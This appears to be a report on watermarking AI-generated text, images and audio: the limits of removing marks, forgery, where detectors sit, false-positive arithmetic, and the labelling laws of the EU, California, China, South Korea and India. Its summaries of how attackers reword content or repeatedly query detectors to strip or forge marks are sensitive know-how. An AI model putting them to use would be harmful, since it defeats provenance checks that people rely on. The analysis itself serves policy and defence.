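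A request for a picture of a harbour at dawn has many acceptable responses. Only a small share can count as marked, because otherwise the detector would often report a mark in unmarked pictures. Someone who keeps making small changes to a marked picture, and rejects those that lower its quality, will move gradually through the set of acceptable pictures. After enough steps, the result is close to a random member of the set, and the chance that it still counts as marked falls to roughly the detector's false positive rate. If that rate is 1 in 1,000, removal succeeds about 999 times in 1,000. Lowering the false positive rate therefore makes removal more likely to succeed.

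Keeping the detector secret does not help, because the attacker in the proof never uses it. The attacker also does not need a generator as capable as the one that made the content. Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on three text marks and on image marks including Stable Signature, and report removing them all with only minor loss of quality. One text mark's average score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, just below a lenient threshold that would wrongly flag 5 per cent of unmarked texts. GPT-4 rated the altered texts slightly below the originals, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to +1.

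In the proof, the attacker can end up with a different picture or essay, as long as it is equally good. A film pirate needs the same film, so the result does not apply directly to Cinavia. Someone faking a picture of a particular person at a particular event has more freedom than the pirate, but less than the proof allows.

### Doubts about the assumptions and the cost

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions on text in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). They made up to 1,000 small changes to a marked text, then asked an AI model which of two originals the altered text came from. The model was right in 98.8 per cent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest. The altered texts were therefore far from a random sample of good responses.

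Judging quality was also harder than Zhang and colleagues had assumed. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared automatic judges' assessments of 795 altered texts with people's. The best judge scored 77 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both approving damaged texts and rejecting good ones. Attacks guided by an automatic judge removed the mark in 26 per cent of cases on average, but the figure was about 10 per cent after people excluded the texts whose quality had suffered.

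The removal rates are stronger evidence than the tracing test, because a text can lose its mark and still resemble the original. But the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improved.

Later results for text are worse for the defender. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, found that rewording a text with a small language model removed 70 to 95 per cent of marks, depending on the type of mark. They measured the change to the text automatically rather than asking people whether the quality had suffered, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 10 per cent.

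In another reply, *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) accept that a skilled person can defeat an individual mark, but argue that removing marks on a large scale would be hard. They would use marks mainly to estimate how much synthetic content circulates on a platform, because such an estimate can tolerate many errors. A phone that labels or blocks individual files cannot tolerate many errors, and weak marks would be useful there mainly against people who make no effort to remove them.

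### What attackers gain from a detector

A detector that answers yes or no lets its owner test altered files until the answer changes. Milis and colleagues, who work at Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how much this helps an attacker by attacking four text marks with different levels of access to the detector. They tried to remove the marks from AI text and to add them to human-written answers. The ranges below cover the four marks.

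| What the attacker can see | Removed by rewording | Removed by changing 10% of words | Forged by rewording | Forged by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70–95% | 2–34% | 0–0.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
| A yes or no for each text | 81–99% | 2–40% | 0.3–1.1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| A score for every word | 99.5–100% | 16–99% | 6–79% | 1–56% |

The yes-or-no detector was less useful for removing watermarks than one might expect, because rewording already worked well without it. Its main benefit was that attackers knew when to stop, so they altered the text less. It hardly helped with forgery. Detailed scores made both removal and forgery much more effective, and a single score for the whole text was about as useful to an attacker as a score for each word.

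These results are for text. A yes-or-no detector might help an attacker more with pictures, because a mark like SynthID survives most ordinary processing, and an attacker without a detector could not easily tell which changes had removed it.

The number of altered copies an owner can test also matters. A Cinavia player needs at least 650 seconds to respond to the Trusted Source Mark, so its owner can run at most about 130 tests a day, or about 60 with a feature film under the primary rule. A phone that checked ten pictures a second could run 864,000 tests a day. The player's slow counting protected unmarked films from false positives, and it also made the player a poor tool for testing altered copies.

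### Marks on authentic material

A false "made by AI" mark could discredit a genuine photograph, such as evidence of a crime, or make a company appear responsible for something its generator never produced. Cao and colleagues warn that attackers could copy a valid mark from a legitimate picture onto harmful content. Film pirates had no reason to forge Cinavia's mark, since adding it to a film would only make the film harder to play. A detector for AI marks therefore has to resist forgery as well as removal.

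Milis and colleagues propose a defence in which the company embeds two signals with separate keys and publishes a detector for only one. An attacker guided by the public detector usually changes the public signal more than the private one, and the company can test for this imbalance. The strongest forgeries passed the public detector almost every time, but the company's private test caught most of them. When attackers allowed for the private test, up to 45 per cent of forgeries passed it. These attackers could see detailed scores from the public detector, so a yes-or-no detector would have helped them less. A phone would hold only the public detector, however, and could not recognise a forgery without a check by the company.

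A genuine mark can also mislead. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that a detected mark means Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file, so a real photograph can carry the mark after someone retouches it with that AI. Susser and colleagues recount that Meta changed its labels after users complained that the labels made authentic photographs with AI edits look entirely AI-generated.

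### Three places for the detector

A detector can be sealed inside each device, as Cinavia's is, or run on its developer's server, as SynthID's does. Researchers have also tried to design marks that anyone can check without holding a secret.

| | Sealed in the device | On the company's server | Publicly verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Every device contains the secret | The company keeps the secret | Checking requires no secret |
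| Privacy | Files stay on the device | The company receives the files | Files stay on the device |
| Speed | Works offline, if the device is powerful enough | Requires an upload and a connection | Works offline, if the device is powerful enough |
| Independent checking | Owners can test the answers but not easily inspect the method | Outsiders can test only as far as the company permits | Anyone can inspect and test the method |

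The main weakness of a sealed detector is that every owner has a copy to take apart. Susser and colleagues explain that in most marks for generated content, the generator and detector share a key, so someone who extracts it from the detector can also forge marks. Makers can disguise the code, as the AACS Robustness Rules require, but researchers got past the banknote detector's protection less than a year after the public learned of the detector. A leak would also be hard to repair, because pictures already in circulation would keep the old mark.

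The same problem affects devices that add marks. A phone that generates pictures offline has to contain the embedder. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, note that running a commercial mark's embedder on users' devices would weaken the mark's security, as would releasing the detector.

A server avoids both problems and lets the company limit testing. Google's app allows about ten image checks in any 24 hours. Its separate SynthID portal, which opened to the public in October 2026, requires users to sign in and bans automated bulk checks. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the portal deletes each upload once it returns a result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. Someone checking one suspicious video this way loses little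 privacy, but a phone that checked every incoming picture would send the company all the pictures its owner received, including private ones.

The company also controls the evidence about its own accuracy. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) studied text marks in *Watermarks Without Verification*. There too, the company sets the threshold, decides who may use the detector and rules on disputes. Anyone who thinks a result is wrong can challenge it only with the company's own tool. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company uses a different key for each customer, which would let it trace content to an account without embedding a name.

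Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday want companies to provide detectors that report scores, so that others can measure error rates independently. The results from Milis and colleagues show why a company might refuse to give everyone these scores. Nemecek and colleagues suggest limiting the scores to accredited parties, which would allow independent checks without giving them to every attacker.

### Marks that anyone can check

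Publicly verifiable marks are modelled on digital signatures, in which a private key creates the signature and a public key checks it. Publishing the public key does not let anyone forge a signature. But a signature no longer verifies if even one bit of the signed file changes, whereas a watermark has to survive compression.

Fairoze and colleagues describe a design that would combine the two. The company calculates a short summary of the picture that should stay nearly the same after ordinary processing. It signs the summary, then hides both in the picture with a robust watermark. The person checking the picture extracts them, verifies the signature with the public key, and calculates a new summary. If the new summary is close enough to the signed one, the mark is genuine. A mark copied from another picture would fail this check because the summaries would differ.

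The researchers prove that the design works if the summary and the watermark are good enough. The summaries available at the time were not, because attackers could make different pictures produce matching summaries. Better image models resisted this attack somewhat more, so the researchers hope future models will make the design practical.

They also built a simpler version that hides the signature in the least significant bit of each colour value. Forging this mark would require breaking the signature, but ordinary compression alters those bits. For text, *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) describes a mark that anyone can also check and that is hard to forge, but the mark needs a long passage and is easy to destroy. In October 2026 Milis and colleagues still knew of no cryptographic mark that was robust, fast and publicly verifiable.

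### Scanning billions of files

Detectors now mostly check files that someone has chosen to submit. Google counts about one million verification requests a day, according to Rijo. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors eventually to check most content people share on the web. That would change what a positive result means, even if the detector stayed the same.

Let p be the share of files that carry a mark, d the share of marked files that the detector finds, and f its false positive rate. The share of positive results that are wrong is

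f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + d·p]

The table assumes that the detector finds 99 per cent of marks. The false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from Google's tests of SynthID-O. The shares of marked files and the figure of five billion files a day are illustrative.

| Files checked each day | Share marked | False positive rate | False reports | Share of positive results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
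| 1 million that people submit | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 0.4% |
| 5 billion, all incoming files | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 4.95 million | 9% |
| 5 billion, all incoming files | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | About 5 million | 50% |
| 5 billion, all incoming files | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 4,950 | 0.01% |

People tend to submit files they already suspect, so a larger share of those files carry marks and few positive results are wrong. A phone that checks everything its owner receives may scan mostly ordinary photographs. If one file in a thousand were marked, half of the phone's warnings would be false.

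A false-positive rate of one in a million would make universal scanning much more accurate, but such a rate is hard to confirm. Google has published no error rate for the portal, though it warns in the help text that the portal can "in very rare cases" report a mark in an unmarked file. If "very rare" meant one in 100,000, scanning five billion files a day would still produce about 50,000 false reports.

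### Errors that fall unevenly

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a detector's overall false positive rate is 0.1 per cent, but the rate is 0.5 per cent for one group that sends a tenth of the unmarked files. That group's files would account for half of the false positives.

*Who Gets Flagged?*, by Nemecek and colleagues, found that only one of seven major watermark benchmarks, AudioMarkBench, reports results by language or population group. Besides the unusual results for Georgian and Esperanto, AudioMarkBench found that detectors accepted forged marks more often on women's speech than on men's under some kinds of alteration.

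For text, they cite evidence that essays by non-native English speakers carry stronger marks than those by native speakers, even when both groups use only the AI help their teachers allow. The AI changes more of the non-native speakers' wording, which leaves more marked words. A teacher who treats the mark as proof of cheating would therefore wrongly accuse more of these students.

Nemecek and colleagues found no published test of whether detection in pictures varies with the people shown or the artistic tradition. They note that the usual tests leave out content such as calligraphy and intricate textile patterns. A maker could set different detection thresholds for different groups, but its devices would then have to classify people by language or background.

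Errors also vary with the kind of content. Very simple pictures have little room for a mark, and a small edit may not leave a detectable one, according to Google's help page. Computer code is also hard to mark because it offers few equally good choices of the next word or symbol. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the open-source version of SynthID's text mark at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The detector found 56 to 59 per cent of marked prose passages of 400 tokens (words or parts of words), but did barely better than chance on code.

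### Many companies, many marks

Every Blu-ray player needs only one watermark detector. A phone that checked generated media might need one for each AI company. If n detectors make independent errors, each with a false positive rate f, the chance that at least one wrongly reports a mark in an unmarked file is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Ten detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, would together wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unmarked files. About 190 organisations have signed the European Union's voluntary code on marking AI content. If each had its own detector, the figure would be 17 per cent. Many signatories will not need a separate mark, but even a few dozen detectors would produce too many false reports for a device that checks every file. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday found no shared interface for checking the signatories' text marks.

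Google's SynthID portal is the closest thing to a common detector for pictures, video and sound in late 2026. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao because all four use SynthID. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that support for Apple will follow. The portal does not read marks that other companies have designed themselves, and it gives the same result for unmarked output from a model on someone's own computer as for a genuine photograph.

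Companies that use the same watermarking technology do not necessarily share their detectors. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company added SynthID to its pictures in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. Its own checking tool, which also reads provenance metadata, covered only OpenAI content at launch. According to Google's help page, the Gemini app likewise recognises only content from Google's AI, although other companies have adopted SynthID. The app can therefore fail to find a mark in an OpenAI picture that OpenAI's tool correctly identifies. Meta reads some other companies' marks and metadata to label posts on its platforms, but Susser and colleagues note that it offers the public no detector.

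If more companies adopt SynthID, a phone would need fewer detectors and produce fewer false reports. But the companies would also depend more on one secret technology. A reliable way to remove or forge SynthID marks might work against every company that uses them. If each company used its own mark, the failure of one would leave the others readable.

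## What the law now requires of generators, platforms and devices

Until recently, AI companies marked their output voluntarily. China, South Korea, India, the European Union and California have since made marking compulsory for many of them. The rules differ on who must preserve a mark, who must look for it and what should happen when someone finds it.

| From | Where | Who has new duties |
|---|---|---|
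| 1 September 2025 | China | Companies offering generators, platforms, app stores and users |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea | Companies offering generative AI |
| 20 February 2026 | India | Online services on which people create or share synthetic media |
| 2 August 2026 | European Union | Providers of newly released generators |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Providers of generators with more than a million monthly users |
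| 2 December 2026 | European Union | Providers of generators released before 2 August |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms, and websites that offer AI models for download |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new models of camera, phone and recorder |

The Californian dates come from AB 853, a 2025 law that amended the state's AI Transparency Act of 2024 (SB 942) and delayed its start by seven months. President Biden ordered federal agencies in 2023 to develop standards for labelling synthetic content, but President Trump revoked the order. Susser and colleagues expect a patchwork of public and private rules instead.

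### Who has to mark generated media in Europe

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on the sound, pictures, video and text that their systems generate or manipulate. It applies to systems released since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a provider, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. A phone maker that sells phones with its own-brand image generator would be a provider even if another company built the generator for it. A company outside the EU is also a provider if people use its system's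 output in the EU, unless the company could not have foreseen that use.

The Commission excludes from Article 50(2) recordings of the physical world that AI has neither generated nor manipulated, so a camera maker doesn't have to mark ordinary photographs. Many phones use AI to improve photographs, but the act exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the original. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission places technical enhancement within that exception. A phone would probably have to mark a photograph if it added a person to the scene, but probably not if it only reduced noise in a dark image.

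The law exempts open-source components but not complete open-source systems. Someone who publishes a complete image generator must make it mark its pictures. Someone who publishes only the model, for others to build into a system, need not, though the European Commission encourages model developers to build marking in. This matters because people can download a bare model and generate pictures with it on their own computers.

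The guidelines let a provider use a single marking technique if it is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough. A video with sound needs a mark in both the picture and the soundtrack. Computer code, where detectors perform worst, needs no mark.

### What the European code adds

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code is more specific than the act. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reports that signatories must both record in signed, time-stamped metadata whether AI generated or manipulated the content and add an imperceptible watermark. A registry of fingerprints or logs is optional.

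The watermark can remain after a screenshot removes the metadata. IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only technology that currently meets the metadata requirement, though the code doesn't name it. IPTC also considers that no existing technique satisfies all four of the act's criteria.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and 266 had signed by 18 November, according to the European Commission's signatory list (2026). Only 103 of the 266 had signed the section for providers, and some of those sell marking or detection tools. The rest had signed only the section on labelling deepfakes and published text, which concerns organisations that use AI systems. Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the provider section. Google announced on 24 July that it was signing, in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

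Lenovo is the only large maker of phones and computers on the list that sells them mainly under its own brands. Apple, Samsung, Sony, Canon and Nikon are absent, as are Adobe, Amazon, Midjourney and xAI. The list records signatures, so it doesn't show whether any of these companies refused to sign. Massin names one of them, Apple, among the companies working with Google on AI transparency tools.

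A company gains some legal certainty by signing the code of practice. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that regulators will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must convince regulators that its own measures are adequate, and the Commission warns that authorities in different countries will assess those measures individually. But the European Union's 2026 amendment states that such codes do not give a company a presumption of conformity, which means regulators need not assume that a signatory obeys the act.

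### What California and Asian countries require in the file

California's act covers pictures, video and sound but not text. A provider must include a "latent disclosure", a mark that people do not see or hear but the provider's detector can find. As far as technically feasible and reasonable, the mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual item, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers must separately offer users a visible or audible label.

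The requirement to identify each item affects the choice of mark. A 16-bit audio watermark has only 65,536 possible values, so a popular voice generator would run out of identifiers almost immediately. A 48-bit payload has about 281 trillion, which is enough, but it is harder to fit into a short recording. The provider could instead put the identifier in metadata and use the watermark only to show that AI made the recording, but the identifier would then be lost if the metadata were removed.

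China requires both a label that people can notice and a hidden one. Under the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, the hidden label goes in the file's metadata and contains the provider's name or code and a number for the item. The measures only encourage providers to add a watermark. A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format of the labels. Users can ask for a file without the noticeable label, but the provider must then make them accept responsibility for labelling it and must keep a record for at least six months.

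South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires companies to label AI-generated output. Its implementing decree lets them use a mark that only machines can read if they tell the user at least once that AI made the content, so people who later receive the file may see no notice. For realistic deepfakes, companies must make the label clear to viewers.

India regulates the online services on which people create and share synthetic media. A service that offers a generator must add a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata or another record of origin with a unique identifier. It may not give users a way to remove either one.

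### California's licence condition

California comes closest to the method that AACS LA used. A provider covered by the act that licenses its generator to another company must require by contract that the licensee keep the generator able to add the hidden mark. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has modified the generator so that it can no longer add the mark. The licensee must then stop using the generator.

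Suppose a company licenses an image generator from a large provider for its photo-editing app, then removes the watermarking step. Under California's act, the provider must revoke the licence within four days of learning of the change. The act gives the licensee no time to restore the mark and keep its licence, whereas AACS LA usually gave player makers thirty days to correct a breach. AACS LA, unlike California's providers, could also choose whether to act.

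The clause has other limits. It protects the generator's ability to add a mark, so it does not cover a licensee that leaves the generator unchanged but strips the marks from the finished pictures. It also does not cover detection of other companies' marks. The 96 hours start only when the provider discovers the change, and the act does not require providers to test licensees' products, so a provider that never checks them may never have to revoke a licence. AACS LA, by contrast, wrote testing and inspection into its agreement.

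Penalties also fall mainly on the provider. It owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year. If a licensee keeps using a generator after losing its licence, government lawyers can seek an injunction and their legal costs, but not the daily penalty. The provider therefore has a financial reason to enforce the licence condition, even if doing so may bring it no commercial benefit. It is unclear whether the provider could enforce such a condition against makers of phones and editing software.

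From January 2027, a related California rule will bar websites from knowingly offering a generator's code or weights for download, whether free or paid, if the generator does not add the required marks. The rule applies to some open models that a contract between two companies would not cover, but it does not affect copies already downloaded.

The federal government could still try to stop parts of the act. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that force AI companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so blocking parts of the act would require a court ruling or an act of Congress. California could argue that a hidden note of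 a file's origin is factual information about a product, because American courts generally let governments require statements of fact more readily than statements of opinion.

### Marks on photographs from ordinary cameras

California is also the only one of these jurisdictions that places a duty directly on makers of recording devices. AB 853 defines a capture device as one that can record photographs, sound or video, and expressly includes phones and voice recorders. For devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028, the maker must give users the option of including a hidden mark that identifies the manufacturer, the device and the time of recording, and the device must add this mark by default.

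This mark is evidence that a camera recorded the picture, so a forger would want to add it to a generated image, whereas they would want to remove an AI watermark. A digital signature suits this better than a watermark that survives editing, because the signature no longer verifies once someone alters the signed file. AB 853 leaves the choice of technique open, but it limits the duty to what is technically feasible under widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA metadata is the most likely way to comply.

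AB 853 requires phones to mark the media they record, but it does not require them to check the media they receive for marks. A phone made in 2028 could sign every photograph its owner takes and still display a generated video without checking it. Phones already in use are exempt, as Blu-ray players made before 2012 were from the Cinavia requirement.

### Who has to leave marks in place

The AI Act does not require platforms to preserve marks in files that users upload, because a platform that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer (the act's term for someone who uses an AI system professionally). A social network therefore does not break Article 50(2) by removing metadata when it compresses a picture. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that platforms are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and help people detect them.

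Signatories of the European code must keep existing metadata marks when someone gives their AI system a file to transform, provided this is technically feasible and the marks follow open standards. Their terms of use must also forbid users to strip metadata deliberately from generated content, according to IPTC. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that signatories promise to do their best to make marks non-removable. These commitments do not bind a company that makes only a file converter.

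California goes further from January 2027, when large platforms must, as far as is technically feasible, avoid knowingly stripping recognised provenance data or digital signatures from the content they distribute. The rule covers social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines that had more than two million monthly users in the previous year. It refers to data that follows widely adopted specifications, so it clearly covers C2PA metadata but may not cover a company's own secret watermark. A platform could still compress a picture so heavily that such a watermark became unreadable.

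China prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or supplying tools for others to do so. This rule applies to individuals and software makers as well as to AI companies. Losing a label by accident when converting a file probably does not break the rule, because it covers only malicious acts. None of these laws requires makers of ordinary editing software to keep an embedded watermark readable after re-encoding.

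### Detectors that people have to use themselves

In Europe, marking without detection is not enough. The European Commission expects a provider to make a detector available for every kind of mark it uses, with results that people can understand. But it interprets the act as requiring the information only when someone decides to check a file and opens the detector. A phone can therefore play a marked video without giving its owner any warning. (Professional users of AI have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly, from which people who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes are exempt.)

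The Commission would eventually like detectors to follow a public standard, protect privacy and run on people's own devices. It allows providers to use their own detectors until such a standard exists. Device makers could already check signed metadata this way, but watermarks are much harder to check because researchers still lack a publicly verifiable mark that is both robust and fast.

The code requires signatories to offer free detection through a public specification, software or an online service. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together. IPTC describes two ways to do this. A common system could route each query to the right detector, or the file could carry a publicly readable "signpost" to that detector. Without either, a program might have to try every company's detector, and each would add false positives. A signpost would avoid most of those tests, but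 it would have to survive re-encoding as well as the mark does.

California requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detector for pictures, video and sound. People must be able to upload a file or submit a link, and other programs must be able to query the detector automatically. The detector must report the origin data it finds but withhold anything that identifies the user who made the content. It does not have to recognise other companies' marks. A provider may restrict access to address a demonstrable security risk, which could justify limits on the repeated tests that help attackers.

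*Who Gets Flagged?*, by Nemecek and colleagues, points out that neither the AI Act nor China's measures require anyone to test whether detection works equally well across languages or groups of people. A detector could therefore work well on average but badly for speakers of a particular language without breaking a specific rule on fairness.

### Platforms that have to check

China requires platforms to look for marks without waiting for a user to ask. When someone uploads a file, the platform must check its metadata for the hidden label. What happens next depends on the evidence:

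| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The platform must also record its own name or code and an item number in the file's metadata. It must respond automatically, as a Cinavia player does, but viewers see only a label and can keep watching. A false positive is therefore less damaging than it would be in a player that stopped the film. The three levels also let the platform express uncertainty.

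When app stores review an app, they must ask whether it offers AI generation and, if so, check the developer's documents on how it labels its own output. This review happens before most users can install the app, much as AACS LA could require tests before a player went on sale. App stores can be a strong point of control because many phone apps reach few customers without them. The measures do not require stores to check whether an app detects labels in other files.

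India requires social networks with at least five million registered users in the country to ask people whether an upload is synthetic. The network must then use technical measures to verify the answer and label content that it confirms as synthetic. A network that knowingly ignores the rules risks losing its legal protection from liability for what users post, so India can enforce them without relying on a fixed fine.

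From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows recognised specifications. They must show users whether reliable data indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera recorded it, and let users inspect the details. Like the duty not to strip data, this duty may not cover proprietary watermarks, because they may fall outside the recognised specifications. Unlike a Chinese platform, a platform covered by California's law does not have to search for other signs of AI if it finds no metadata.

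### Penalties and enforcement so far

A provider that breaks Article 50(2) can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The higher figure applies to large companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, whereas a Blu-ray manufacturer owed a fixed $1 million for each design that broke the watermark rules.

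The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group of companies. The office also supervises AI systems in very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. Under the amendment, the office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and order it to correct a breach. If the company ignores the order, the office can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. For the company in the example, that is almost €1.4 million a day.

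The amendment also refers to withdrawing an AI system from the market or recalling it. AACS LA could not demand a recall over a missing Cinavia detector. A recall is easier for an online generator, which its provider can switch off, than for a model that people have already downloaded.

No fine under Article 50(2) appears to be public as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence about compliance, because the duty has applied to older systems for only a few days, and the AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before it decides. The office must publish its final decisions, so future penalties should be easier to trace than AACS LA's private notices were.

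In November 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced action, including removal from app stores, against a group of apps that had broken the country's labelling rules. South Korea's government, by contrast, promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The maximum fine there is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

### How many generators comply

In *Missing the Mark* (2025), the best-known count, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators before the European duty began and judged that only 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking. Some of the others may have added marks since then. Because the figure counts generators rather than pictures, the marked share of all generated pictures could be much higher if the largest providers mark their output.

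The law has changed what at least one large company does. Every Claude model that Anthropic has released since 2 August 2026 marks its text, and users cannot turn the mark off, according to Nemecek and colleagues in *Watermarks Without Verification*. Some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest. A program advertised as removing the mark gained more than 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. This reaction gives providers a reason to do no more than the law requires, and a competitor that left out the mark might attract some of those customers.

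When Nemecek and colleagues wrote their paper, outsiders also had no public tool to test the text marks that Anthropic and Google had deployed. Anthropic had promised a public detector, but until it was available, outsiders could only test the published method on other models. For pictures, a researcher can inspect the metadata directly but usually needs the provider's detector to find the watermark. A researcher with that access could usefully audit each system by generating several hundred pictures, uploading and screenshotting them in ordinary ways, and counting how many the detector still recognises. Checking only that a provider has announced a watermark would not reveal whether the mark survives a single save.

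### Duties by actor

The table includes the duties that California has scheduled for 2027 and 2028. The European code binds only its signatories. China's ban on malicious removal applies to every row, so the table does not repeat it.

Device makers have to embed marks only if they offer a generator themselves or, from 2028, if they sell new recording devices in California. None of these laws requires a phone, television, media player or editing program to look for a mark in an incoming file or to act on one it finds. Only platforms have to check content automatically, and the required response is a label.

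| Actor | Embed | Preserve | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a generator | All five jurisdictions | European code, for metadata in files that users submit | Must offer a detector in the EU and California | Detector reports its result when someone asks |
| Company that licenses a generator | California, must keep the marking function | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
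| Website offering models for download | California from 2027, may not knowingly offer models that do not mark | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Large platform | China, adds its own metadata | California from 2027 | China and India; California from 2027 | Shows a label or origin data |
| App store | None | None | China, checks apps' labelling documents but not media files | None for media files |
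| Maker of cameras, phones and recorders | California from 2028, for the device's own recordings | None | None | None |
| Maker of editing software without AI generation | None | None | None | None |
| Maker of televisions and media players | None | None | None | None |

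## Whether licences could bind the makers of today's media tools

None of these laws requires phones or editing programs to check incoming files for marks, so that duty would have to come from somewhere else. AACS LA imposed such a duty on player makers by contract, under conditions that made refusal very costly for them.

Every maker of Blu-ray players needed device keys, and only AACS LA issued them. The makers were established manufacturers, few enough that AACS LA could test their players and take the companies to court. Unlicensed machines could not play the encrypted discs.

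AACS LA also wanted the detectors, because film companies had helped to found it. A licensor with the same power over manufacturers but no films to protect would have had little reason to require a feature that the manufacturers' customers disliked.

Keys have a further advantage over most other hooks, because a licensor can withhold them without going to court. A maker that infringes a patent or breaks terms of use still has a working product until someone sues.

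### Seven possible hooks

| Hook | Who would be bound | What refusal would cost | Whether anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use for AI models | Companies that build products on someone else's model | Access to that model | Yes, for adding marks |
| C2PA signing certificates | Makers that want others to trust their signatures | Recognition as a trusted signer | Yes, for signing |
| App-store rules | Developers of phone apps | Most of their customers | China's stores check labelling documents |
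| Licence for Google's Android apps | Most Android phone makers outside China | The Play Store, YouTube and Maps | Apparently not for marks |
| Patents on video and audio codecs | Makers of devices and software that play or record media | A lawsuit, or a change of codec | Apparently not |
| Chips | Phone and camera makers that buy them | A change of supplier | Yes, for signing |
| Government purchasing | Companies that sell to public bodies | Public contracts | Yes, for provenance metadata |

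### Terms of use for AI models

Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their leading models on their own servers and sell access to them. They can cut off a customer without going to court, so access works much like a key. Sometimes one company develops a model and another offers it to the public. Susser and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which builds products on OpenAI's models. A condition in a developer's contract could therefore cover products made by other companies.

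California already requires some providers to use their contracts to keep the marking function in place. A provider could go further and let photo-editing companies use its generator only if they check imported pictures for AI marks and preserve any they find. No large provider appears to have done this.

An editing company that objected to the condition could switch to another generator, and the provider would lose the sale. Fábrega and colleagues note that marking even their own output seems unlikely to suit providers' business interests. Making customers look for other companies' marks would benefit providers even less. The largest providers could all impose the same condition, but agreeing on customer terms with competitors may break competition law. A camera or television maker that doesn't offer AI generation would lose nothing by refusing the condition.

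### Signing certificates from C2PA

A C2PA signing certificate is the closest modern equivalent to a device key. The maker's product uses a secret key to sign each file's provenance metadata, and the certificate lets others check who signed. To apply, a maker signs a legal agreement and submits diagrams and documentation, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. If C2PA accepts the product, a certification authority on its trust list can issue the certificate. Checking tools then report the product's files as "trusted", whereas a file with an intact signature from a maker outside the list is only "valid".

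C2PA launched this conformance programme in June 2025. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) reports that by mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. The programme began with two security levels and is eventually meant to have four, according to LF Decentralized Trust (2025). At first, applicants assessed their own infrastructure, with independent checks planned for later (Trust Over IP, *The C2PA Conformance Program*, 2025). Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the highest level available at launch, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

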